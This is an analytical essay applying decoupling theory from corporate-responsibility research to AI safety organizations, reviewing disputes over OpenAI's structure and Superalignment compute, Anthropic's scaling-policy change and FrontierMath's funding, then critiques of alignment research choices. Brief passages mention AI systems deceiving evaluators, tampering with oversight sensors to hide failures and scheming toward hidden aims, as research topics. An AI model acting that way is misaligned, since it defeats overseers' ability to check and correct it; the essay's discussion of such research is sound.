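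The researchers found two routes to a policy-practice gap. Three companies took the one they called evasive decoupling. Outsiders knew relatively little about practice inside these companies. Their managers saw corporate social responsibility (CSR) mainly as a way to reduce risks and less as a source of new business, and they disagreed about what the company's responsibilities were. One company ran CSR from its communications department, and the other two from corporate relations. An executive at one of the three said the company had won awards for its reputation but still had to change its behaviour.

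The researchers called the other route emergent decoupling, and it also fitted three companies. At these companies, outsiders made conflicting demands and managers disagreed about what the company owed society. Headquarters wrote a company-wide policy but left much of the implementation to regional or business units, which interpreted the policy differently or copied it imperfectly. An environmental campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China said that even headquarters did not know enough about conditions there. All three were in chemicals or high technology, where outsiders were well informed and concealment was hard.

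To measure how much companies could hide, Crilly and colleagues asked outsiders to score companies' social performance from 1 to 10 and compared the answers with a rating agency's scores. In banking and food, the outsiders consistently gave higher scores than the agency did, which suggested that companies in those industries could easily hide poor practice. But not all companies used this opportunity. Of the two food companies in the study, one neglected its policy, while the other, whose managers saw corporate social responsibility as a source of business opportunities, carried its policy out.

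The two routes had a coverage of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left much of the decoupling unexplained. One bank had the features of a company that implements its policy, but its record was mediocre. It had adopted the policy in 2004, later than the others, and subsequent ratings suggested that its practice was improving. This fits Haack and Schoeneborn's warning that researchers who study a policy too soon after its adoption may mistake slow implementation for hypocrisy.

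All these results concern the policy-practice gap. The researchers mainly assessed whether CSR had become part of how a company worked, although one of the four measures included progress towards the company's own targets. They did not measure whether communities were healthier or rivers cleaner, so a company could score well while its policy achieved little.

### Asking the people a programme was meant to help

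Athanasopoulou and colleagues did try to judge results. They compared two mining companies (SouthMining and NorthMining), a water utility (WaterCo) and a tobacco company (TobaCo), all pseudonyms. They used 81 interviews with managers and 70 reports, newspaper articles and web pages to identify 13 CSR initiatives that a company had clearly carried out and whose outcome they could assess.

The researchers assessed each initiative by asking whether managers and the intended beneficiaries thought it had achieved its aim. They recorded low means-ends decoupling if both groups thought it had, and high decoupling if both thought it had failed. In three cases managers claimed success but beneficiaries did not, so the researchers gave more weight to the beneficiaries' view. In total, they rated decoupling as low in six initiatives and high in seven.

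Managers reported success for nine of the thirteen initiatives, and beneficiaries agreed about six of those nine. Beneficiaries never reported a success that managers had not. The sample is too small to estimate a general rate, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about any organization's assessment of its own effects, including a nonprofit's.

The worst failure was at NorthMining, which had set up a partnership with local authorities to bring economic benefits to people near one of its mines. According to the head of its legal department, the company obeyed the laws and paid its taxes, but the money ended up outside the region. The local authorities were corrupt. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people died. The company had done what it set out to do but missed the goal, and this was clear without a formal evaluation.

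SouthMining ran an HIV programme that the researchers counted as a success. Within three years, about 86% of its HIV-positive employees had registered for treatment, and nearly half of those had started it. (The researchers altered such figures slightly to protect the company's identity.) The programme's stated aim was better health in local communities. Treating employees is a plausible step towards that aim, but these figures do not measure community health.

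The better pair of companies differed from the worse pair in how they learned. At SouthMining and WaterCo, local managers found out what was happening around their sites and adapted the programmes accordingly. Athanasopoulou and colleagues call this experimental implementation. NorthMining and TobaCo gathered information centrally and standardized their programmes across the company. TobaCo's foundation against child labour, for example, made the same modest efforts everywhere, such as building schools. A difference in the main source of outside pressure does not explain the contrast, since managers at all four companies named regulation most often.

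The exceptions within each company also fit the explanation. SouthMining didn't gather local knowledge for a whistle-blowing scheme meant to make its mines safer, and the scheme's beneficiaries considered it a failure. NorthMining did gather such knowledge when it provided services to some communities, and those services succeeded.

This agrees with Wijen's warning about uniform rules. It is also uncomfortable for funders because, as the researchers point out, outsiders find it harder to evaluate an organization that experiments than one that does the same thing everywhere.

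The explanation fits the four companies closely, but the researchers developed it from those same companies, so it still needs to be tested on others. For five of the 13 initiatives, they lacked data on either local knowledge or local adaptation. Some of the evidence about what beneficiaries thought came from managers or from organizations that spoke on beneficiaries' behalf. Managers who believe that a programme works may also be more likely to describe it as responsive to local needs, which would make effectiveness and responsiveness appear connected even if they were not.

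The researchers also didn't compare the communities with similar ones that had no programme. Residents' satisfaction is good evidence that something improved, but it can't show what would have happened without the programme, since another employer or a public clinic might have provided the same help.

### AI ethics staff in technology companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applies decoupling directly to AI, though its subjects worked mainly in companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of teams responsible for values such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Four worked in machine learning without that responsibility. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

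The ethics staff found their colleagues friendly and willing to help in principle, but had much more trouble getting their recommendations carried out. Product teams cared most about launching new software, so they were likely to set aside a safeguard that might delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for measurable results, and the harm an ethics team had prevented was hard to measure. Because the ethics staff had little authority, they relied on working relationships, which frequent reorganizations broke up. Those who objected anyway took a personal risk, which was greatest for people from marginalized backgrounds.

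Ali and colleagues call AI ethics a good candidate for means-ends decoupling, partly because its outcomes are hard to measure. Yet much of what they report seems to be a gap between policy and practice. If a team shelves a recommendation to meet a launch date, the safeguard is never put in place, so it can't succeed or fail. They also cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. Whether ignoring ethics staff counts as a policy-practice gap again depends on what the company promised. It does if the company promised fair products, but not if it promised only to employ ethics staff.

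The evidence that goals went unmet comes from the staff's own accounts of their influence. The researchers did not measure harm to the public. They approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined, often because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, or those with the most serious grievances may have been the least free to, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The firms in the sample had at least about 6,000 employees, and one of the four researchers worked at Google. The findings describe ethics work at large firms around 2022 and are not evidence of how AI companies handle severe risks in 2026. They also concern employees whose managers could overrule them, and an independent nonprofit is in a different position.

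### Results within reach and out of reach

Most of the organizations in these studies had some nearby result that a determined researcher could have checked, even if no one did. A soup kitchen can find out whether people still come for meals, and the director of one told Bromley and colleagues that its planning included asking whether the community still needed it. An ethics team can find out whether a product still treats one group of users worse than another. Child labour on cocoa farms is difficult to observe, but inspectors can count the children they find at work. Athanasopoulou and colleagues cite a 2022 report in which the Fair Labor Association said that Nestlé's monitoring system had not substantially reduced child labour many years after the company introduced it.

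Outsiders can check an AI safety group's nearby results, such as the postponed release in the earlier example, just as they can check whether a miner registered for treatment. But none of these studies offers a method for checking whether the group reduced existential risk. Asking the beneficiaries would not help, because nobody can tell from experience whether their chance of dying in an AI catastrophe fell last year. Researchers also could not wait for a failure as plain as the one at NorthMining, because that failure would be the catastrophe.

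The test that Bromley and colleagues used for their 49 charities would be easy to apply to AI safety groups, but the result would be known in advance, because no leader of such a group can know for certain that its work has lowered existential risk.

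## The view that AI safety groups say one thing and do another

The charge that AI safety groups say one thing and do another is easier to test than any claim about their effect on the world, because checking whether an organization did what it promised does not require measuring existential risk.

There are also reasons to expect the charge to be true. Policy-practice gaps tend to occur where monitoring is weak, as it often is in this field. Many promises are voluntary, and funders cannot investigate every applicant. A bold promise attracts donors, recruits and the goodwill of officials as soon as an organization makes it, but keeping it takes money and time later. An organization that runs short of either can let the promise lapse and hope that nobody checks.

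### What would count as proof

To show a policy-practice gap, a critic has to point to a specific public commitment, a record of what the organization did, and a mismatch between the two that no announced change of plan explains. A nonprofit that promises to study one AI model, then tells its funder and readers that it will study another, has changed its commitment. It has a gap if it switches models without telling them and keeps advertising the original study, provided the mismatch lasts.

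The condition about announcements is lenient, because an organization that expects to break its policy can avoid a breach by publishing a new one the day before. Without that condition, however, every change of mind would count as a broken promise. Enough of the record is public to apply this test to four disputes.

### OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

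Four years later, OpenAI (2019) set up a company that could take investors' money, because it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It capped investors' returns, with a limit of 100 times the original investment for first-round investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI warned that it might change these arrangements "as the world changes", but said it was committed to its mission "legally and personally".

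OpenAI's first proposal for its next restructuring would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, and in May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Delaware's attorney general obtained further commitments before she agreed in October not to object. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, those directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

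The arrangement for excess profits no longer exists. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary shares, and OpenAI says all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in the company's value. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and maintained that OpenAI was still a nonprofit with the same mission.

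Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board had used its power once, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. But the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several of the directors who had removed him stepped down (Kahn, 2024). The episode supports Weissman's doubts about how much the board's formal power matters in practice.

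Whether OpenAI broke a promise is a separate matter. In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI described itself as a nonprofit but did not promise never to add a business, and it made its later changes in public. Elon Musk, a founding donor and co-chair, sued over the move away from the original structure. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports OpenAI's defence that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict is not evidence for either side.

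OpenAI's tax filings offer better evidence of a gap. American charities must describe their mission on a public form each year, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. In 2018 OpenAI deleted a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. It kept the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return through its 2023 filing, four years after it had created a company for investors. OpenAI later wrote that under the 2019 structure it "intended to make significant profits" to pay back shareholders. OpenAI could answer that the form described only the nonprofit, which owed investors nothing, and that the company's own rules put the mission ahead of returns. Even so, a donor who read only the form would have been misled about the enterprise as a whole.

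The filings are weaker evidence that OpenAI gave up on safety. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI reduced the mission to one sentence, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and left out the word "safely". But it had already used nearly the same sentence in its 2019 announcement, where it added that it would attempt to build safe systems. The change of wording is also weak evidence of how the staff spent their time.

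### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort. According to Kahn, the company was to provide this computing power over four years. The promise was unusually specific because it stated a share, the stock of computing power it would come from, and a purpose.

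Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 after both of its leaders resigned. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

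One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20% in the pledge. It might have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due only a little over 4% by the time OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, so a share far below 20% at that date does not prove a breach on its own.

The refused requests and the disbanding strengthen the case. Even if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the computing power later, the team no longer existed to receive it. OpenAI made the pledge in the same sentence in which it introduced the team, which weakens any argument that alignment work elsewhere in the company counted towards the total. Kahn reports no announcement withdrawing or reducing the pledge before the team closed. Afterwards, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out a different approach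 to safety, with more emphasis on testing models under development.

Of the four disputes, this is the most convincing example of a policy-practice gap. However, the allocation figures are not public, and Leike confirmed a shortage without giving a percentage. It is also unclear from the reporting whether OpenAI's leaders meant the pledge when they made it and later put other work first. If so, researchers in the field would class the gap as unplanned rather than deliberate.

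### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's commitment to pause when its safeguards fell behind as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force until February 2026 still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

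Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay development in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has a significant lead in building highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and its own fall short of theirs. Anthropic turned most of the stricter safeguards for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

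To show a breach, a critic would need evidence that a model crossed a threshold while the old pledge was in force, that the required safeguards were missing, and that Anthropic went ahead anyway. The published policies contain no such evidence. By its own account, Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the higher levels, and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution where it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold (Anthropic 2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. On the available evidence, Anthropic changed its commitment without breaking it, and it published the new policy with its reasons.

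In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow the company closely disagree. They object partly to how firm the pledge had seemed. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. In its defence, Anthropic (2023) had stated in the first version that the framework would "evolve over time". The critics have good grounds to trust the next pledge less, but misplaced trust in a promise is different from a gap between the promise and the company's actions.

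Anthropic came closer to breaking a smaller promise, made in 2023, to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. In March 2025, two months before the activation, Anthropic had announced a related change in the policy's changelog. It had dropped a general commitment to define the evaluations for each level by the time it built models at the level below, but this change concerned evaluations rather than safeguards.

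The changelog also shows that Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated ASL-3, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats did not warrant such protection. That may be right, but an organization that can change a requirement just before it applies will seldom fail to meet it. Anthropic also judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave it a reason not to report that one had. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had issued three more versions.

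### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI also had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing.

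Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role and received it only around the time OpenAI announced o3, which scored 25.2% on the benchmark against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, but to judge the result, readers needed to know that the company advertising it had paid for the test and could see most of the answers.

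More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many did not know about OpenAI's involvement. Replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that the contract had restricted disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later added that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are compatible if Epoch could mention a sponsor but could not name it. In that case, the contract only partly explains why Epoch did not tell many contributors about the funding.

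Epoch admitted the mistake, but the dispute does not fit the test well because critics have not identified an earlier public commitment to disclose sponsors that Epoch broke. The clearest conflict is with Epoch's stated mission of helping the public understand AI capabilities accurately. Epoch also corrected the record, which is evidence against a lasting problem. It has since promised to tell contributors and the public about industry funding and data access from the outset, so concealing a sponsor now would be a clear gap between policy and practice.

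### Companies, hybrids and independent groups

| Dispute | Type of organization | Did practice depart from a standing commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Nonprofit that became a hybrid | Arguably, in the mission statement it filed for 2019 to 2023; it announced the changes of structure |
| Computing power for Superalignment | Hybrid | Probably, on the word of unnamed sources |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Company | No breach shown; Anthropic changed the pledge |
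| FrontierMath | Independent nonprofit | No specific earlier promise identified; conflict with Epoch's mission |

Three of the four disputes concern a company or a hybrid. The fourth is about disclosure at Epoch, an independent nonprofit that is only marginally an AI safety group, since it describes its purpose as measurement rather than reducing risk. OpenAI started as an independent nonprofit, but it set out to build advanced AI. Its history is a reason to doubt that nonprofit status alone will keep an organization to its founding plan once it needs investors, but it isn't evidence that groups which only study AI systems neglect the work they promised.

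The disputes are also an unrepresentative sample. Reporters follow OpenAI and Anthropic closely, and a pledge that includes a percentage is easy to check against what happened. A nonprofit with five employees could abandon a project without any press coverage. The shortage of scandals among small groups is therefore weak evidence that they keep their promises.

For those groups, the purpose that a funder states when it publishes a grant would be a better source. A researcher could draw 30 organizations at random from a list such as the 89 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025. Once the work was due, they would look for each promised output and, if it was missing, for a notice that the plan had changed. This would give a rate of broken commitments, which a collection of disputes cannot provide.

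The wording of the grants would limit what the researcher could find. If a grant pays for a test of whether AI models deceive their evaluators, and two years pass with no test and no explanation, there is a gap between what the group said it would do and what it did. If the grant is for general support of AI safety research, almost any paper will fit it. For example, the size of Redwood Research's $36 million grant doesn't show what Redwood agreed to do with the money. Its investigation of the Hugging Face breach would be a normal use of general support, but a departure from a grant for one research programme.

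Epoch's contract is the only agreement in the four disputes that specifies what an independent group had to deliver. OpenAI ordered 300 problems, Epoch built the benchmark around them, and OpenAI then ordered harder ones. Epoch did what it agreed to do, judged by what OpenAI ordered.

Defenders of AI safety groups can rely heavily on this point. A research group's main product is published work, so if a promised paper never appears, the group's funder and other researchers can see that it is missing. A group that finds its plan isn't working should change it, and if the group announces the change, it has deceived nobody.

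This reply is convincing about missing papers, but less so about facts that a finished paper does not reveal. The Superalignment team published research in December 2023 while, by its members' account, it was short of computing power. FrontierMath worked as a test while contributors did not know who had paid for it. Someone who only counted outputs would have missed both problems.

### The mission or the grant

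The defenders assume that a group's commitment is the project it agreed to carry out. But donors to AI safety groups usually want to reduce the risk from AI, and the groups raise money by saying they will try. On this view, the mission statement is also a promise, and a group has a policy-practice gap if it delivers every report its grant requires while its staff know the reports have nothing to do with the mission.

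American law gives this argument some support. Charities must describe their mission on forms filed with the tax authority, which, as Willison notes, can use the description to judge whether a charity deserves its tax exemption. Because the forms are public, nonprofits have also come to use them to signal their missions, according to the Fletcher School. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She used that position to obtain commitments about the mission even though OpenAI had not breached any particular grant.

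A donor may have less power. According to Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk had given his money without conditions and so had no charitable trust to enforce. The jury's finding about the deadline left that argument undecided. A ruling on it would settle only what one donor could demand in court, and a charity can have a duty to the public to pursue its mission even if it owes the donor no such duty.

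If a group's mission statement is a commitment, it is more reasonable to read it as a promise to do work that the staff believe has a chance of helping than as a promise of a result. If it promised a result, every group whose work failed would have broken its word, and there would be no difference between policy-practice and means-ends decoupling.

On that reading, the same twelve evaluation reports, if they change nothing, can belong to either gap, depending on what the staff believe. If the staff believe the reports will make developers more careful, the group has kept its promise but chosen an ineffective means. If the staff privately think the reports are useless and write them to get the grant renewed, they are not doing what they told donors they would do.

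The counter-reply therefore makes the accusation more serious but also harder to prove. A group can no longer refute it just by listing its publications, but a critic would need more than a list of failures to prove it. Showing that people knew their work was irrelevant would require internal messages, candid interviews or testimony from former staff, and none of the four disputes provides such evidence about an independent nonprofit.

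Staff may also fall between sincere error and deceit if they suspect that their reports do not matter and avoid asking anyone who could tell them. They do not know that the work is irrelevant, so accusing them of deliberately breaking a promise would go too far. But a promise to try to reduce a risk plausibly includes some effort to find out whether the attempt is working, and a group that avoids the question does not keep that part of the promise.

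## The view that AI safety groups do the work but the work does not reduce the risk

Some critics accept that the staff of AI safety groups are sincere and publish the papers they promise, but doubt that the papers have much effect on whether humanity survives.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most people in his field, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, work on easy problems instead of problems that could decide humanity's fate. He compares his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He argues that most alignment researchers are bringing a solution no closer with their work.

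Other critics make a weaker claim, that if a project were useless, neither its staff nor its funders would find out. This could be true even if most of the work were valuable, so it would establish means-ends decoupling only on the evidential reading, whereas Wentworth alleges decoupling on the causal reading.

### How well the theory's conditions fit

According to Ali and colleagues, Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling to be more common when outcomes are hard to measure, people inside the organization "champion an external cause", and the organization's environment is fragmented, so that different outsiders want different things. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics work in companies fit this description. AI safety nonprofits fit it less well, although their outcomes are clearly hard to measure, at least for their final goal.

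The condition about an external cause fits a bank with an enthusiastic environmental officer. The bank can carry out her whole programme without getting any better at banking, because the cause came from outside its business. The condition does not fit an AI safety group, however deeply its staff may believe in the cause, because the cause is the group's business. Strong belief could still keep people at work without evidence that the work helps. It could also make them look harder for such evidence, since someone who fears extinction has more reason to want to know whether the work helps than someone who only wants a salary.

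The groups also answer to several audiences, including donors, officials, academic reviewers and the companies that give them access to models. But one funder dominates the field, and some critics complain that its funders and researchers think too much alike. If the critics are right, the groups' funding environment is not very fragmented.

One condition clearly holds and the other two are doubtful. Even if all three held, that would show only that a gap was likely. Critics of AI safety funding also need their own explanations, because the process that Bromley and Powell describe begins with growing demands for accountability, and these critics say that funders demand too little of it.

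### Why easy problems attract researchers

Wentworth mainly blames selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a research problem. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob picks debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress and carries on. Funders can see Bob's results but not whether they help humanity survive, so they keep paying him. If this happens to enough newcomers, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

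Wentworth thinks individuals also avoid hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, realizes that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the failure. She doesn't know how to begin, so she returns to something easier and justifies it afterwards. She might say that the easier version is still useful, or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he says, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

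This account explains why the work would continue even if it failed, which any charge of means-ends decoupling has to do. Bob has his grant and Carol has her friends' approval, and neither is deceiving anyone.

But the selection argument shows only that a line of research can grow without being useful, so its popularity is poor evidence of its value. It does not show that Bob's work is useless, and Wentworth himself says that, under his model, the easy problems could be the right ones. His stronger claim depends on detailed objections to particular research programmes. He takes that claim as given and refers doubters to earlier essays, including one by Nate Soares. Soares argued that the field was neglecting a "hard bit" of the problem, which is that an AI system's good behaviour may not keep up when its abilities jump.

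If the selection model is right, newcomers who start on hard problems should give up or lose funding sooner than equally able newcomers who start on easy ones. People with several years of secure funding should also choose harder problems than people who must renew a grant every six months. Researchers could check both predictions, but Wentworth offers no figures on either.

Readers replied to Wentworth's post with anecdotes. One, who had met 100 to 200 AI safety people in about two years, wrote that the vast majority did tractable, comfortable work. Another had kept writing papers for longer than seemed right, partly because short grants required visible progress. A reader who teaches people how to think had seen that students who hit a wall tended to go quiet rather than flinch, and that seemed to be when the real thinking happened.

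Wentworth also claimed that the field recruited mainly through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In his view, these clubs supplied typical science undergraduates who lacked the technical knowledge to make progress on the hard problems. In the discussion of his post, a reader with figures from the MATS training programme replied that only about 20% of its participants in roughly the last four rounds had been undergraduates. AI safety student groups ranked sixth among its main sources of applicants. The figures cover only one programme, but they are evidence against his account of recruitment. They do not affect the story of Alice and Bob, which could also happen to professionals.

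### When tractable work is worth doing

One reader defended the drunk's choice to search under the streetlight. If the keys might be there, he has some chance of finding them, while he may have almost none in a dark park.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the drunk's keys have a 20% chance of being under the light and an 80% chance of being in the park, and that he would spot them nine times out of ten in the light but only one time in ten in the dark. Searching under the light then succeeds 18% of the time and searching the park 8%, so he is right to search under the light. A critical review of Wentworth's post argues similarly that much of the research he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". The calculation depends on the 20%, however. Wentworth thinks the true figure is close to zero, and in the original joke the drunk knows that he lost his keys in the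 park.

Tractable work may also produce tools that matter later. In another reply to Wentworth, a commenter recalled that many language researchers had dismissed neural networks as a shallow imitation of understanding. Early papers on making the networks larger attracted little attention, yet that approach produced today's AI systems. A reader also quoted a 2017 post in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. These examples show that practical work can come before understanding, but they are all successes, and nobody has listed the inventions that led nowhere.

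Wentworth agreed that progress can be indirect and proposed a test for it. Useful work should still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and AI systems have changed in ways nobody can yet predict. He thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might pass. Although he considered 90% of it poor, he said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. This exception is large, since another critical essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, calls one branch of interpretability probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. Wentworth's charge of uselessness therefore applies to much of the field's work but not all of it.

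A project with useless results may still train the person who does it. Readers who defended MATS said it gives newcomers mentors, critics and a view of the whole field, and that newcomers can drop a poor project afterwards. One opponent answered that the programme uses up their energy and places them among people who expect them to keep doing similar work. A researcher could compare these predictions by following graduates for five years and recording how many move to problems they themselves consider more important.

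### Disagreement about which problems are decisive

A critic who says that researchers avoid the decisive problems has to know which problems those are. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes almost the opposite complaint to Wentworth's. It is sceptical of Paul Christiano, a former leader of OpenAI's alignment team, because he was trying to solve alignment with mathematical proofs. According to the essay, nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuition. A reply to Wentworth went further and called the kind of theoretical work he favours a castle in the clouds.

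Another reply pointed out that the essays Wentworth relies on do not list the same core problems. Christiano had also published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If experts disagree this much, many of them must be wrong, and a researcher who refuses to leave a hard problem may be working on one that does not matter. On this view, clinging to a doomed approach has been about as common a mistake as choosing an easy one.

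The disagreement is a good reason to doubt any one critic's list, but it gives less reason for confidence in the work itself. Much of the experimental work is useless if Wentworth is right, and the same is true of much of the theory if his opponents are right. Unless both kinds of work help, a good part of the field has a means-ends gap on the causal reading, and nobody can say with confidence which part.

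A funder in this position could reasonably support several approaches and expect most to fail, provided it stopped funding those that the evidence suggested were not working.

### Projects that fail without anyone noticing

Critics who make the weaker claim sometimes speak of "hidden failure". They reason that a project reduces risk only if people adopt its results and those results help. The effect is roughly the product of the two, so even wide adoption achieves nothing if the results don't help prevent a catastrophe. A group can observe adoption by counting users or citations, but it has no such count for whether the results help.

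A project can fail in this way because it tackles a problem that hardly affects extinction risk, because its solution does not work, or because the staff carry out a good plan badly. A business that makes such mistakes usually loses customers, but an AI safety group can make them and still keep its readers, reputation and grants.

Ordinary research projects are easier to judge. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* cites a research and development consortium that missed the goal of a joint project although its partners had put substantial resources into it. Researchers could see that the consortium had missed its goal, so its means-ends gap was not hidden.

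If hidden failure is common, a paper's early popularity should be a poor guide to its later usefulness, and groups should close far more often for lack of money or staff than because they conclude that their work did not help. A researcher could test the first prediction by asking developers which of the most cited AI safety papers of 2020 they have since used to build a safeguard.

Proponents of the hidden-failure argument explain how a useless project could survive, but so far they have not counted any that did. They could hardly do so, because a failure is no longer hidden once someone identifies it. The argument is also difficult to refute, because every sign of success is compatible with hidden failure. It gives reason to doubt any particular project, but it does not show that most projects fail.

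Some failures are also less hidden than the name suggests, because experts can often give specific reasons in advance why a project is unlikely to help, and researchers can publish what did not work. One reader of Wentworth's post said cognitive neuroscientists had wasted a great deal of effort repeating studies that others had tried without result and never reported. Alignment researchers do not depend on journals in the same way, but the reader suspected that they too were slower to report a lack of progress. The share of published work that reports a negative result would be a rough measure of how willing researchers are to report failures.

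*What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, explains why sincere people may not notice such failures themselves. The future could go in so many ways that almost anyone can imagine one in which their own work helps. For instance, some researchers defended speeding up AI development by arguing that it would use up the easy gains and slow later progress. The essay calls one version of this defence unfalsifiable, because its supporters can always imagine a worse alternative.

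This essay supports its argument with a detailed history, mostly of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where careers depended on building more capable models. That history is weak evidence about a nonprofit that does not build models. The author also does not claim to be confident that the companies' progress has been bad for the world.

### A small circle of funders and researchers

When nobody can measure the result, people have to judge which work is good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that too few people make these judgments and that they know one another too well. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and a close-knit group of like-minded donors funds much of the training of new researchers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving.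 Many of the field's researchers and funders also live near one another and share friends. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too. This gives Transformer a reason to be gentle, so its criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the funder.

The essay's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings to explain how it produces its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers ignored the established conferences and rediscovered existing methods. Wentworth is also a critic of the field's judgement, but interpretability is the area he was most willing to exempt from his criticism.

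Transformer also cites researchers who compared studies of "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with ape-language research from fifty years ago. They warned that a small group of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

If insularity distorts the field's judgement, outsiders should rate the same work differently from insiders, and applicants with friends among the funders should do better than equally good applicants without them. Someone could test both predictions by sending anonymised papers and grant applications to reviewers inside and outside the field. Transformer relies on interviews, funding figures and examples, and reports no such comparison. It concludes that ideas get too little scrutiny and that research is concentrated in too few clusters, but it does not claim that the research is useless.

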